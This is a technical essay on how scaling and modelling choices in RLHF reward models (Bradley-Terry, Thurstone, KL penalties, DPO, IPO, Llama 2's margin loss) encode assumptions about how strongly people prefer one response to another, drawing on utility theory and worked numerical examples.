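# How reward scaling choices encode assumptions about the strength of human preferences

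## What a reward number says about how much people prefer something

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments of their output. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to assign a number, r(x, y), to any prompt x and response y. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses receive higher numbers. Engineers usually adjust these numbers before the algorithm uses them, often just to keep training stable. They may multiply them, cap them, subtract an average or divide by a standard deviation.

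Rescaling a reward can change what it implies about preference strength, meaning how much more a person values one output than another. Ordinal information gives only the order of the outputs, while cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the differences between them. A rescaling can preserve the order and still change every conclusion about strength. Whether that does harm depends on how the reward is used afterwards. Economists studied the same problem in utility theory long before language models existed, and the theory gives a fairly exact account of which operations are harmless.

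### From comparisons to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic RLHF pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Post-training also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF is used mainly for style and for preferences too subtle to check automatically.

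Scaling enters this pipeline early, with the labels. Annotators often grade how much better one response is instead of only picking a winner. Some use a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better"; Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no tie for its early Claude models. In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This discards the strength of the preference, so a correct medical answer chosen over a dangerous one is recorded the same way as a smooth sentence chosen over a clumsy one.

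*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way to fit a reward model to these records. Training maximizes the average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r is the reward, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. The Bradley-Terry model takes σ(Δ) to be the probability of choosing one response over another, where Δ is the difference between their rewards. Because training uses only this difference, adding 7 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change how well the model fits, and the data don't determine the zero point for each prompt. The size of Δ, though, comes partly from the data and partly from the assumed logistic curve.

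Policy training comes last. The policy π is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and π_ref is the policy before this stage of training. The usual objective is to maximize

E_π[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the first term is the average reward and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The weight β sets the price of moving. Engineers can rescale the rewards before they enter this expression. They can also rescale the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than a baseline and which sets the size and direction of each training update. And they choose β, whose meaning depends entirely on the units of r.

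### Order and strength

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option always gets a higher number. If the numbers only need to preserve this order, any increasing transformation of the function works equally well. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) define an ordinal utility function this way in *Choice-based cardinal utility*. Early twentieth-century economists found they could rebuild most of the theory of consumer demand on such functions. Many of them went further and treated preference as only a ranking. On that view, "she prefers chocolate to coffee more than she prefers tea to herbal tea" has no defined meaning.

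An example in Smith and Dyer (2021), *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, shows that a ranking leaves out how much better one option is than another. A doctor weighing job offers values San Francisco at 100, Boston at 60, Los Angeles at 40, Chicago at 15 and Ann Arbor at 0. Taking the square root of each value gives 10, 7.7, 6.3, 3.9 and 0, which keeps the cities in the same order but can reverse which of two improvements is larger. On the original scale, moving from Boston to San Francisco adds 40 points and moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago adds 15. After the square root, the first move adds 2.3 and the second adds 3.9.

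A few comparisons of differences hold under every increasing transformation. The step from Ann Arbor to San Francisco is larger than the step from Chicago to Boston on any scale that keeps the order, because Chicago and Boston both rank between Ann Arbor and San Francisco. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, argues that economists should stop saying without qualification that utility differences are ill-defined under ordinal utility. For most pairs of steps, though, the order alone doesn't determine which is larger.

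Ruling out the square root requires asking the doctor to compare the improvements between options. In difference measurement, a person ranks these improvements as well as the options, and the analyst looks for a function v such that going from y to x is a bigger improvement than going from z to w exactly when v(x) − v(y) > v(w) − v(z). Multiplying v by a positive number or adding a constant preserves these comparisons, but other transformations generally do not. Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, call the result an interval scale for preferences under certainty. Like temperature in degrees, it has an arbitrary zero and unit. The comparisons determine v this tightly only if the set of options is rich enough. With only five cities, Chicago could score 16 instead of 15 without changing the order of any two differences.

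Critics have long doubted that it means anything to ask people to compare the strength of two preferences. Smith and Dyer cite the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant." His objection has substance because no real or hypothetical choice corresponds to the answer. Dyer replies that people are willing to compare improvements and seem to find doing so meaningful. Annotators make a similar comparison when they click "much better" or "slightly better", but their willingness to do so does not show that two annotators, or one annotator on two days, use those words for the same difference in strength of preference.

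### Gambles and differences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's choices between gambles can yield numbers that carry more information than a ranking. Suppose a person can rank any two gambles, ranks them transitively, has no abrupt jumps in preference as probabilities change, and never reverses a preference when the same third gamble is mixed into both in the same proportion. Then there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which replaces u with a·u + b, where a > 0.

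Choices between gambles now yield comparisons of differences. If someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x, then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x),

which rearranges to u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). Nobody had to ask about strength. In practice the method proved delicate. When the philosopher Patrick Suppes and two colleagues tried it in the 1950s, they needed an event that their subjects regarded as exactly even, and found that people seemed to have preferences between heads and tails. They ended up engraving nonsense syllables on the faces of a die. As Baccelli and Mongin recount, the data were inconclusive all the same.

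Post-war economists were confused for some time about the separate question of whether these utility differences measure preference strength. In *Between Worlds*, Moscati and Zappia (2024) credit Daniel Ellsberg with first clarifying, in a 1954 article, the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used "utility". The von Neumann–Morgenstern function is an index for choices between gambles, and those choices depend on more than the value of the prizes.

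Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, describe a choice between 500,000 francs for certain and an even chance of 1.5 million francs or nothing. Many reasonable people take the certain sum, although the gamble is worth 750,000 francs on average. Suppose, for illustration, that two people both value getting nothing at 0 and 1.5 million at 100, so the gamble has an average value of 50. One values 500,000 at 60 and takes it because 60 is more than 50. The other values 500,000 at only 40, but takes it because he hates the thought of walking away with nothing. A utility function that fits his choice must put 500,000 above 50, even though he values it at only 40. An observer who sees only this choice cannot tell the two people apart. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, argue that conventional measures of risk attitude confound strength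 of preference with the attitude to risk taking, and they set out to separate the two.

Bouyssou and Vansnick prove that a von Neumann-Morgenstern function need not match the strength of a person's preferences, although the French economist Maurice Allais maintained for decades that it must if the person has such a function. They also state the condition under which the two match: for any 50-50 gamble between two prizes, the certain outcome that the person considers just as good must lie exactly halfway between the prizes in preference strength. People do not seem to meet this condition reliably. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, a field study that questioned 253 farmers in two consecutive years, found that risk attitude and strength of preference are distinct constructs.

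A scale that is unique up to a positive linear transformation does not necessarily measure strength of preference, because the uniqueness holds only within a chosen format. The exponential of expected utility ranks all gambles just as expected utility does, but it is no longer an expected value. Smith and Dyer show the same thing without gambles, using a person whose strength of preference for a life is q·√l·u(c), where q is the quality of health, l the length of life and u(c) the value of consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking of all lives unchanged, and this additive form is also unique up to a positive linear transformation. Yet the halfway point between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1 is 0.6 on the original scale and about 0.45 on the logarithmic one. An analyst who used the additive form to measure how much an improvement in health matters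 would be wrong, even though it ranks every pair of lives correctly.

A language model's policy is a gamble too, since it gives each response some probability for every prompt. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) therefore extend the theory to policies. They show that preferences over whole policies obey the four axioms if and only if they rank policies by total expected reward, Σ_x Σ_y π(y|x)·r(x, y), for some reward function r. Prompts correspond to states of the world, and the reward for a response can depend on the prompt.

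So the number that RLHF averages has to be a utility in the gambling sense, one that represents choices between risky options. A developer who collects judgments of preference strength, in words or in money, and maximizes their average is assuming that the judgments are already on that utility scale. If the developer would give up some average quality to avoid a rare disaster, they need to apply a nonlinear transformation to the judgments before averaging them.

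Lambert is more critical of the whole foundation, arguing that essentially none of the axioms' conditions hold in RLHF because preferences drift during labeling, depend on context and framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions that a single reward number combines. This objection applies more to annotators than to the theorem, because Whitfill and Slocum take the relevant preference to be the model developer's own, and a developer can at least resolve to be consistent. But the data still come from annotators, so the labels still contain their inconsistencies.

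### Which rescalings leave the ranking of policies alone

Suppose that the developer does have a reward function of the right kind, and that an engineer replaces r by some r′. Whitfill and Slocum prove that the two rank all policies alike by expected reward if and only if

r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x),

where a > 0 is the same number for every prompt and b(x) may differ from prompt to prompt but not between responses to one prompt.

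To prove this, let U(π) and U′(π) be the total expected reward of a policy under r and r′. If r and r′ rank policies the same way, then U′ = f(U) for some strictly increasing function f. Suppose we mix two policies, following the first with probability λ and the second otherwise. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so under both reward functions the mixture's score is the weighted average of the two policies' scores. Hence f(λs + (1 − λ)t) = λf(s) + (1 − λ)f(t) for all scores s and t that policies can reach. An increasing function with this property is a straight line, so U′ = a·U + constant, and the average of r′ − a·r is the same for every policy. Since we can change a policy on one prompt only, moving probability freely among the responses to that prompt, this average can stay constant only if r′ − a·r is equal for all of them. That common value is b(x). Conversely, adding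 b(x) to the reward adds the same total to every policy's score, because each prompt's probabilities sum to one.

The reward model's training doesn't fix a zero point for each prompt, and b(x) allows for this. Using a single a for all prompts is more demanding because it requires one unit of reward to represent the same amount of improvement on a medical question as on a limerick. Multiplying only one prompt's rewards by 10 breaks this condition, as does any curve or cap that shrinks large differences more than small ones.

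In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, model A beats model B by 100 units on one prompt because it avoids a critical medical error. Model B beats model A by 0.2 units on each of two other prompts, with better spelling and more flair. B is ahead two to one if we count wins, but A is ahead 100 to 0.4 if we sum the values. The table shows how some simple operations change the totals if the losing response always has a reward of 0.

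| Operation on the rewards | Total for A | Total for B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.4 | A |
| Multiply every reward by 10 | 1,000 | 4 | A |
| Add 50 to both responses to the second prompt | 150 | 50.4 | A |
| Replace every reward above 1 by 1 | 1 | 0.4 | A |
| Replace every reward above 0.3 by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | B |
| Divide each prompt's rewards by the gap between its two responses | 1 | 2 | B |

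The cap at 1 fails the affine test but still gets this comparison right. Failing the test means that the cap reverses the ranking of some pair of policies, and only experiments can show whether such a pair occurs in training.

Preference strength matters because improving a policy's responses to some prompts can limit its improvement on others. The prompts share the capacity of the network's weights, or training limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. If the policy could answer every prompt independently, without such limits, a good training algorithm would not need to choose between A and B. It could take the better response on all three prompts, and the order of responses within each prompt would determine the best policy. Whitfill and Slocum, who prove that no algorithm given only orderings can always select the best model, looked for this competition between prompts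 in a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons with no separate reward model. Average loss fell, but 27% of the 100 validation examples they followed ended with a higher loss than they had at the start. This is one run, and some of the increases may be ordinary noise, but it suggests that training improves responses to some prompts while making others worse.

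### What changes under a KL penalty

The affine test concerns expected reward alone. With the KL penalty in place, the best policy has a closed form, which Calandriello and colleagues give with τ in place of β:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

This follows from normalizing the right-hand side so that the probabilities sum to one. For each prompt, the objective then equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when π and π* are the same.

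Adding a constant b(x) to every reward for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies all the weights for that prompt by the same factor, which cancels. Multiplying every reward by a has the same effect as dividing β by a, since exp(a·r/β) = exp(r/(β/a)). If the starting policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy with β = 1 picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time. Tripling the rewards, or cutting β to a third, raises this to 95%. Unless the engineer adjusts β to match, a common multiplier therefore changes the trained model even though it preserves the ranking by expected reward.

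Engineers who set a limit on KL divergence instead of a penalty avoid the problem, since the policy with the highest expected reward within that limit does not depend on the reward's units. Whitfill and Slocum note that, by Lagrange duality, the penalty and the limit are two forms of the same constraint. They kept the penalty in their experiments, so they rescaled their labels of preference strength to match the standard deviation that Bradley-Terry models produce. Otherwise β would have restricted one of the methods they were comparing more strongly.

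Multiplying rewards by a different amount for each prompt is equivalent to using a different β for each prompt. In the three-prompt example, suppose the starting policy gives the two responses to each prompt equal probability and β is 1. With the original rewards, the best policy almost always avoids the medical error and chooses the better-styled response 55% of the time. Dividing each prompt's rewards by the gap between its two responses keeps their ranking the same, but the best policy then chooses the better response 73% of the time on all three prompts. It chooses the responses with better spelling and style more often than before, but it also gives the dangerous medical answer 27% of the time.

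Some uses of a reward model don't depend on how its rewards are scaled. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Any strictly increasing transformation picks the same winner, even if the transformation differs for every prompt. The only danger is a cap that gives the top few responses the same reward. But if a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring tenth for further training, rewards from different prompts are compared directly, so even the constant b(x), which was harmless in the cases above, affects which responses are kept.

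## The Bradley-Terry model: reading strength from how often people agree

Records of which response people chose don't directly measure how strongly they preferred it, so developers who use the Bradley-Terry model infer strength from how often people agree. Training gives a response a much higher reward than the alternative if nearly everyone picks it, and gives the two similar rewards if people split almost evenly.

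### From a share of votes to a reward difference

Suppose that many people compare the same two responses and a share p of them choose the first. If Δ is the first response's lead in reward, the average training loss on this pair is

L(Δ) = −p·log σ(Δ) − (1 − p)·log σ(−Δ).

The derivative of log σ(Δ) is 1 − σ(Δ), and after some cancelling L′(Δ) = σ(Δ) − p. The loss therefore falls while σ(Δ) is below p and rises once σ(Δ) is above it. The minimum lies where σ(Δ) = p, which gives

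Δ = log(p/(1 − p)).

A 60% majority gives a reward difference of 0.41, a 90% majority 2.20 and a 99% majority 4.60. A unanimous choice gives an infinite difference. The difference grows faster as agreement nears 100%, so going from 90% to 99% adds 2.40, compared with 0.41 for going from an even split to 60%.

### Value divided by noise

Psychologists were inferring strength from frequencies long before machine learning. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), L. L. Thurstone supposed that a person's impression of a thing varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever of two things makes the better impression at that moment. If the two impressions vary independently, the distance between the things on his scale is

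S₁ − S₂ = x·√(d₁² + d₂²),

where d₁ and d₂ are the standard deviations of the two impressions. The number x comes from the proportion of judgments that favor the first thing, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve.

Thurstone understood that the proportion of judges who prefer one specimen to another doesn't alone determine the distance between them. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* he describes three specimens, A, B and C. The perceived excellence of B varies 1.5 times as much as that of A, and that of C varies 1.5 times as much as that of B. He places B above A by one of A's standard deviations, and C above B by one of B's. The distance from B to C is then 1.5 times the distance from A to B, but judges prefer C to B as often as they prefer B to A, 71% of the time.

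Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Each item has a positive number π, and people choose the first of two items with probability π₁/(π₁ + π₂). If r = log π, this probability equals σ(r₁ − r₂). Bradley's review, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main applications of such methods. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea.

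In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out the model's assumptions about annotators: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the one with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would give Thurstone's model instead, and Sun and colleagues attribute the choice of the logistic to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects other derivations of the same formula and adds a proof that, under plausible constraints, the model is the simplest one by an explicit measure of simplicity. None of these derivations is evidence about how annotators' errors are actually distributed.

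Let v₁ and v₂ be the true values and s the scale of the noise. The probability of choosing the first response is then σ((v₁ − v₂)/s), so choices reveal only the ratio of the value difference to the noise scale. A difference of 1 with a noise scale of 0.5 and a difference of 10 with a noise scale of 5 both give σ(2), or 88%. More comparisons between the same two responses could not distinguish these cases.

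This does harm if noise differs between prompts, as it probably does. If noise were the same everywhere, s would only set the unit of reward. Suppose lay annotators can hardly tell a safe drug dose from a dangerous one, so only 60% choose the safe answer, while 99% notice a spelling mistake and choose the answer without it. The reward differences are then 0.41 for the dose and 4.60 for the spelling. Expected reward ranks policies correctly only if the same multiplier applies to all prompts, and here that multiplier, 1/s, is smallest for the questions annotators find hardest to judge.

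Even with equal noise, agreement can be a poor guide to importance. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error in a response with replacing dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements about the same strength. Adding intermediate responses would not necessarily help. A developer could collect medical answers with increasingly serious errors and add up the reward differences between neighbors, but the total would measure how many noticeable steps separate the best answer from the worst, not how much harm each step does.

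### When every label is unanimous

Most preference datasets contain a single comparison for each pair of responses. The observed p is then always 0 or 1, even if the next annotator would have disagreed. The loss on such a pair is −log σ(Δ), which is 0.31 when Δ is 1, 0.05 when Δ is 3 and 0.00005 when Δ is 10. It keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite reward difference minimizes it.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty fails to restrain the policy when Δ is infinite. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of the better response by exp(Δ/β), so an infinite Δ means it never gives the other response, however large β is. Suppose that 80% of people prefer one response, the starting policy gives both equal probability, and β is 10. With the correct Δ of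 1.39, the best policy gives the preferred response 53% of the time. If Δ is estimated from a single label in that response's favor, it is infinite, and the best policy gives the response 100% of the time. With three labels, this still happens about half the time, because that is how often three people drawn from this population will all choose the preferred response.

The danger is greatest for DPO, which fits the policy directly to the labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is less affected because its reward models underfit the labels. The best fit would require infinite rewards, but underfitting keeps them moderate, so the KL penalty can still restrain the policy.

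Some years earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had changed the model itself in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the human responds at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate however large the reward difference Δ is. The predicted probability becomes 0.9·σ(Δ) + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%.

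Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of labels are random clicks caps the predicted probability at 95% but does not limit the reward difference Δ. Under this assumption, a 90% majority implies a difference of 2.83 instead of 2.20, because random clicks account for half of the dissent, and any majority of 95% or more implies an infinite difference. The assumption mainly keeps occasional labeling mistakes from shrinking large differences. When Δ is 10, a single wrong label adds 10 to the ordinary loss but only 3 to the modified one. Their method discourages large differences through a separate penalty on large network weights, which they tuned to keep the loss on held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

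Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO). They showed that, when the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximize the average of log(p/(1 − p)) minus the KL penalty, where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases the logarithm by 2.31, more than five times as much as raising p from 50% to 60%. IPO replaces the logarithm with p itself. Since p cannot exceed 1, the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. In an example with two responses, where everyone prefers the same one and the starting and comparison policies choose each half the time, the best IPO policy gives the preferred response 99% of the time when β is 0.1, 62% when β is 1 and 51% when β is 10, while DPO gives it 100% of the time at every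 β.

The IPO training loss on a labeled pair is proportional to (h − 1/(2β))², where h measures how much training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. In both DPO and IPO, β·h acts as the reward difference, so IPO's target for that difference is exactly 1/2 on every labeled pair. If a share p of people choose the first response, the conflicting targets average to p − 1/2. IPO therefore replaces one assumption about preference strength with another, that strength grows in proportion to the majority's lead.

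The table compares these assumptions. Each entry gives the implied strength as a multiple of the strength implied by a 60% majority.

| Model | 60% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 5.4 | 11.3 | infinite |
| Thurstone, with equal noise for all items | 1 | 5.1 | 9.2 | infinite |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% random responses | 1 | 6.3 | infinite | infinite |
| IPO | 1 | 4 | 4.9 | 5 |

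The models give similar preference strengths for moderate majorities but different ones when people are close to unanimous. IPO removes the infinities, but it still gives the spelling fix and the medical correction similar scores, both close to the maximum.

The original evidence for IPO (2023) came from toy problems. In one, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained policies over three responses for 18,000 steps, using three labels that formed a consistent ranking. DPO always ended with a policy that produced only the top response, whatever the value of β, while IPO stayed near the starting policy when β was large. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* reports that language models trained with either DPO or IPO on unrelated preference data lost significant performance on HellaSwag, GSM8K and MATH, three benchmarks of common sense and mathematics. A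 likely reason is that the IPO loss covers only responses in the dataset. The proof that it has a single best policy requires the data to cover every response that the starting policy can produce, which no language dataset does. Theorists still use IPO because its best policy has an explicit formula. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses that formula to separate the effect of how developers sample responses from the effect of the starting policy.

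### What else sets the size of the difference

In practice, training stops long before any reward difference becomes infinite, and where it stops depends partly on factors unrelated to how strongly people feel.

When nearly everyone agrees, a small error of fit can greatly change the reward difference a model learns. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how such errors affect a preference that the model predicts from two others. Reward differences add up, so the difference between responses i and j is the difference between i and k plus the difference between k and j. In their example, 99% of people prefer i to k and 2% prefer k to j, which implies that 67% prefer i to j. Two training runs each miss the 99% by about one percentage point, learning 99.99% and 98.01% instead. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts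 that 99.5% of people prefer i to j in the first run and 50% in the second. (The paper prints 96% for the first figure, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) The two runs are almost equally accurate on i versus k, yet their reward differences for that comparison are 9.2 and 3.9. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the same sensitivity affects every smooth model that turns score differences into probabilities between 0 and 1, so replacing the logistic with a normal curve would not remove it.

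A reward model usually computes its reward by multiplying the hidden state, the list of numbers in the network's last layer, by a fixed set of weights, so it can also widen a reward difference by making some hidden states larger. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Bradley-Terry training makes the sizes of the hidden states vary too much. They identify this as the main reason why reward models keep improving on familiar data while getting worse on new prompts and responses. They added a penalty that pulls the sum of the rewards in each training batch towards zero. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, this raised accuracy on complex preference tasks by more than 5%. A policy trained on the resulting rewards wrote responses 40% shorter and won 7% more often on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

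These gains suggest that many of the extreme rewards reflected something other than quality. The penalty restrains pairs whose rewards are both very high or both very low, and Hong and colleagues show by experiment that this is enough to make the model more robust. The penalty does not limit Δ directly, so a pair with rewards of +50 and −50 incurs no penalty.

A more direct distortion comes from how similar the two responses look to the network. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, split the size of each training update into two factors. One is the prediction error, 1 − σ(Δ). The other depends on the distance between the hidden states of the two responses. Under plain gradient descent, the step changes Δ by

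(learning rate) × (1 − σ(Δ)) × ‖∇(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))‖²,

where the last factor tends to grow with the square of that distance. At the same prediction error, a pair that is twice as far apart can therefore gain about four times as much reward difference from one step.

A correct program and a copy with one logical error look much more alike than a refusal and a harmful answer. Xie and colleagues found that the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. Two answers that differ only by a wrong digit in a drug dose would presumably show the same pattern. To correct for this, NormBT divides each pair's loss by its distance relative to a running average. This removes an accidental influence on update strength but adds no information about how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. On one of their training sets, NormBT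 raised the reasoning score from 75.4 to 80.7 for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 71.7 to 76.9 for a 3-billion-parameter one. Overall averages rose by less than two points, and scores on difficult chat comparisons fell slightly.

The logistic curve is itself a choice, and *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) proposes learning the curve from the data. The method alternates between fitting the ratings with the curve held fixed and fitting the best non-decreasing curve with the ratings held fixed. Training error never rises from one round to the next. Yamasaki reports better predictions and rankings on synthetic data and on results from English football, American baseball and men's tennis.

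Without a fixed curve, the ratings depend only on how the differences rank by size, as in difference measurement. This assumes less than the logistic curve does, but it still requires that more agreement always means a larger difference. Yamasaki did not test the method on language models. Sports data include win rates from repeated matches between the same players, but a reward model trained on one comparison per pair has no such rates.

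### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues reply that a reward model's purpose is to identify good responses, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do, even if it changes the differences between rewards. They call preserving the order in this way order consistency, and show that Bradley-Terry training does it. So does a simpler method, in which an ordinary classifier learns to predict whether a response won its comparison and the classifier's score serves as the reward. They ran more than 12,000 experiments across six base models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise, and concluded that the classifier is an effective alternative.

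The argument is sound for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the responses to one prompt. It fails when training involves a tradeoff between a frequent small gain and a rare large loss. Suppose a policy can learn either to answer medical questions directly, giving a correct answer 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time, or to refer every question to a doctor. Let the true rewards be 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a referral and −20 for a dangerous answer. Answering directly is worth −1.1 on average, so referral is better. A reward model that scores the dangerous answer at −2 still ranks the three outcomes correctly, but direct answers then average 0.7 and training will favor them.

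### Does generalization recover strength?

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) present a method for learning preference strength from signals such as response time. In the appendix, they also give the best available argument that standard training already captures some of that strength. The cross-entropy loss favors accurate probabilities, and under the Bradley-Terry model accurate probabilities require accurate reward differences. Neural networks tend to give similar inputs similar outputs, so even with one label per pair, labels on similar pairs act like repeated labels on a single pair. This would not work if the network could memorize each pair separately. Suppose that 1,000 pairs each contain one slightly more concise response, and annotators choose it 620 times. A network that cannot tell these pairs apart minimizes its loss by giving all of them a reward difference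 of about 0.49, the log-odds of 62%, even though each label alone would push its pair's reward difference towards infinity.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known utilities by measuring the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the utility differences. A correlation of 0 means the model has learned nothing about strength, and 1 means it has learned the relative sizes perfectly. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored reliably above 0, even when the choices contained no noise. Choice frequencies carry no information about strength in that case, so the models must have learned it from the structure of the utility function. The researchers call strength learned this way indirect, potentially weak and dependent on the model's assumptions. Their simulations also use a single utility function for all the choices, whereas real annotators may want different things.

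They add that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, it gives no basis for comparing a poem's reward with a program's. This leaves the zero point for each kind of prompt undetermined, which is harmless when a developer maximizes expected reward. The size of the reward differences within each kind is a more serious problem. Pooling similar pairs recovers how often people agree about them. If annotators nearly always reject both spelling mistakes and dangerous medical advice, a network that generalizes perfectly will assign a large reward difference in both cases.

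Whitfill and Slocum tested how well this inferred strength matches what people report. They asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better response, then trained one model on these amounts and another on plain choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. On held-out pairs, the model trained on amounts predicted them with 55.92% lower squared error. The test favored that model because it used the same kind of label the model was trained on. Squared error also penalizes a model that gets the relative sizes right but in the wrong unit, so a correlation would have been a cleaner test. Still, a gap this large would be unlikely if choices alone supplied most of the information about strength.

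## Llama 2's margin and its removal in Llama 3

Annotators' choices may only partly show how strongly they prefer one response to another, so a developer can also ask them directly and use their answers in the reward model's loss. Meta did this in 2023 for the chat version of Llama 2 by adding a margin term, which it removed a year later in Llama 3.

### A number for each label

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model and had to pick one. The annotator then marked the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest label covers both people who see no real difference and people who cannot judge. An annotator who can't tell a safe drug dose from a dangerous one would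 presumably use it, even though the difference matters.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), treats all four labels alike. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin m from the reward difference, which gives

−log σ(Δ − m),

and made m larger for stronger labels. They tried two schedules. The small one sets m to 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest label to the weakest, and the large one to 3, 2, 1 and 0.

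The margin m shifts the loss curve to the right. The gradient that pushes the two rewards apart has magnitude 1 − σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. When the rewards are equal, this magnitude is 0.50 without a margin and 0.95 with a margin of 3. At Δ = 3, it is 0.05 without the margin and 0.50 with it. Training with the margin therefore keeps widening the gap on pairs labeled as strong preferences long after the ordinary loss would have almost stopped widening it.

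Both schedules space the labels evenly, so they treat the step from "slightly better" to "better" as equal to the step from "better" to "significantly better". Meta chose this spacing, since the annotators' labels gave only an order. The large schedule triples the small one's margins, which assumes stronger preferences behind the same labels. It isn't just a change of units, because under the logistic curve a Δ of 1 always means a 73% chance of winning.

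### Small gains in accuracy and two clusters of scores

Touvron and colleagues tested three versions of their helpfulness reward model on comparisons held out from training. The table shows how often each version gave the higher reward to the response the annotator chose.

| Label | Small m | Large m | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
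| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The average gain is half a point at best. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, so the test set had at most 14,000, which gives a single accuracy figure a standard error of about 0.4 points. All three versions were tested on the same pairs, so comparisons between them are more precise than that, but the paper reports no repeated runs. The pattern across labels is more persuasive, because accuracy rises with the size of the margin in each of the top three rows, and the biggest gain, 1.6 points, is on "significantly better" pairs. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on such pairs matters most for improving the chat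 model.

Accuracy on near-ties, however, was 0.7 points lower under the large schedule than under the small one. Both schedules give these pairs a margin of zero, so the loss function for them was the same. A likely explanation is that the strongly labeled pairs contributed a larger share of each update under the large schedule.

The version with no margin was trained without using the strength labels, yet it was right on 79.1% of "significantly better" pairs and only 54.5% of near-ties. Annotators also agreed with one another more often on the clearer pairs. Agreement evidently carries some of the same information as the labels, so the margin could add less.

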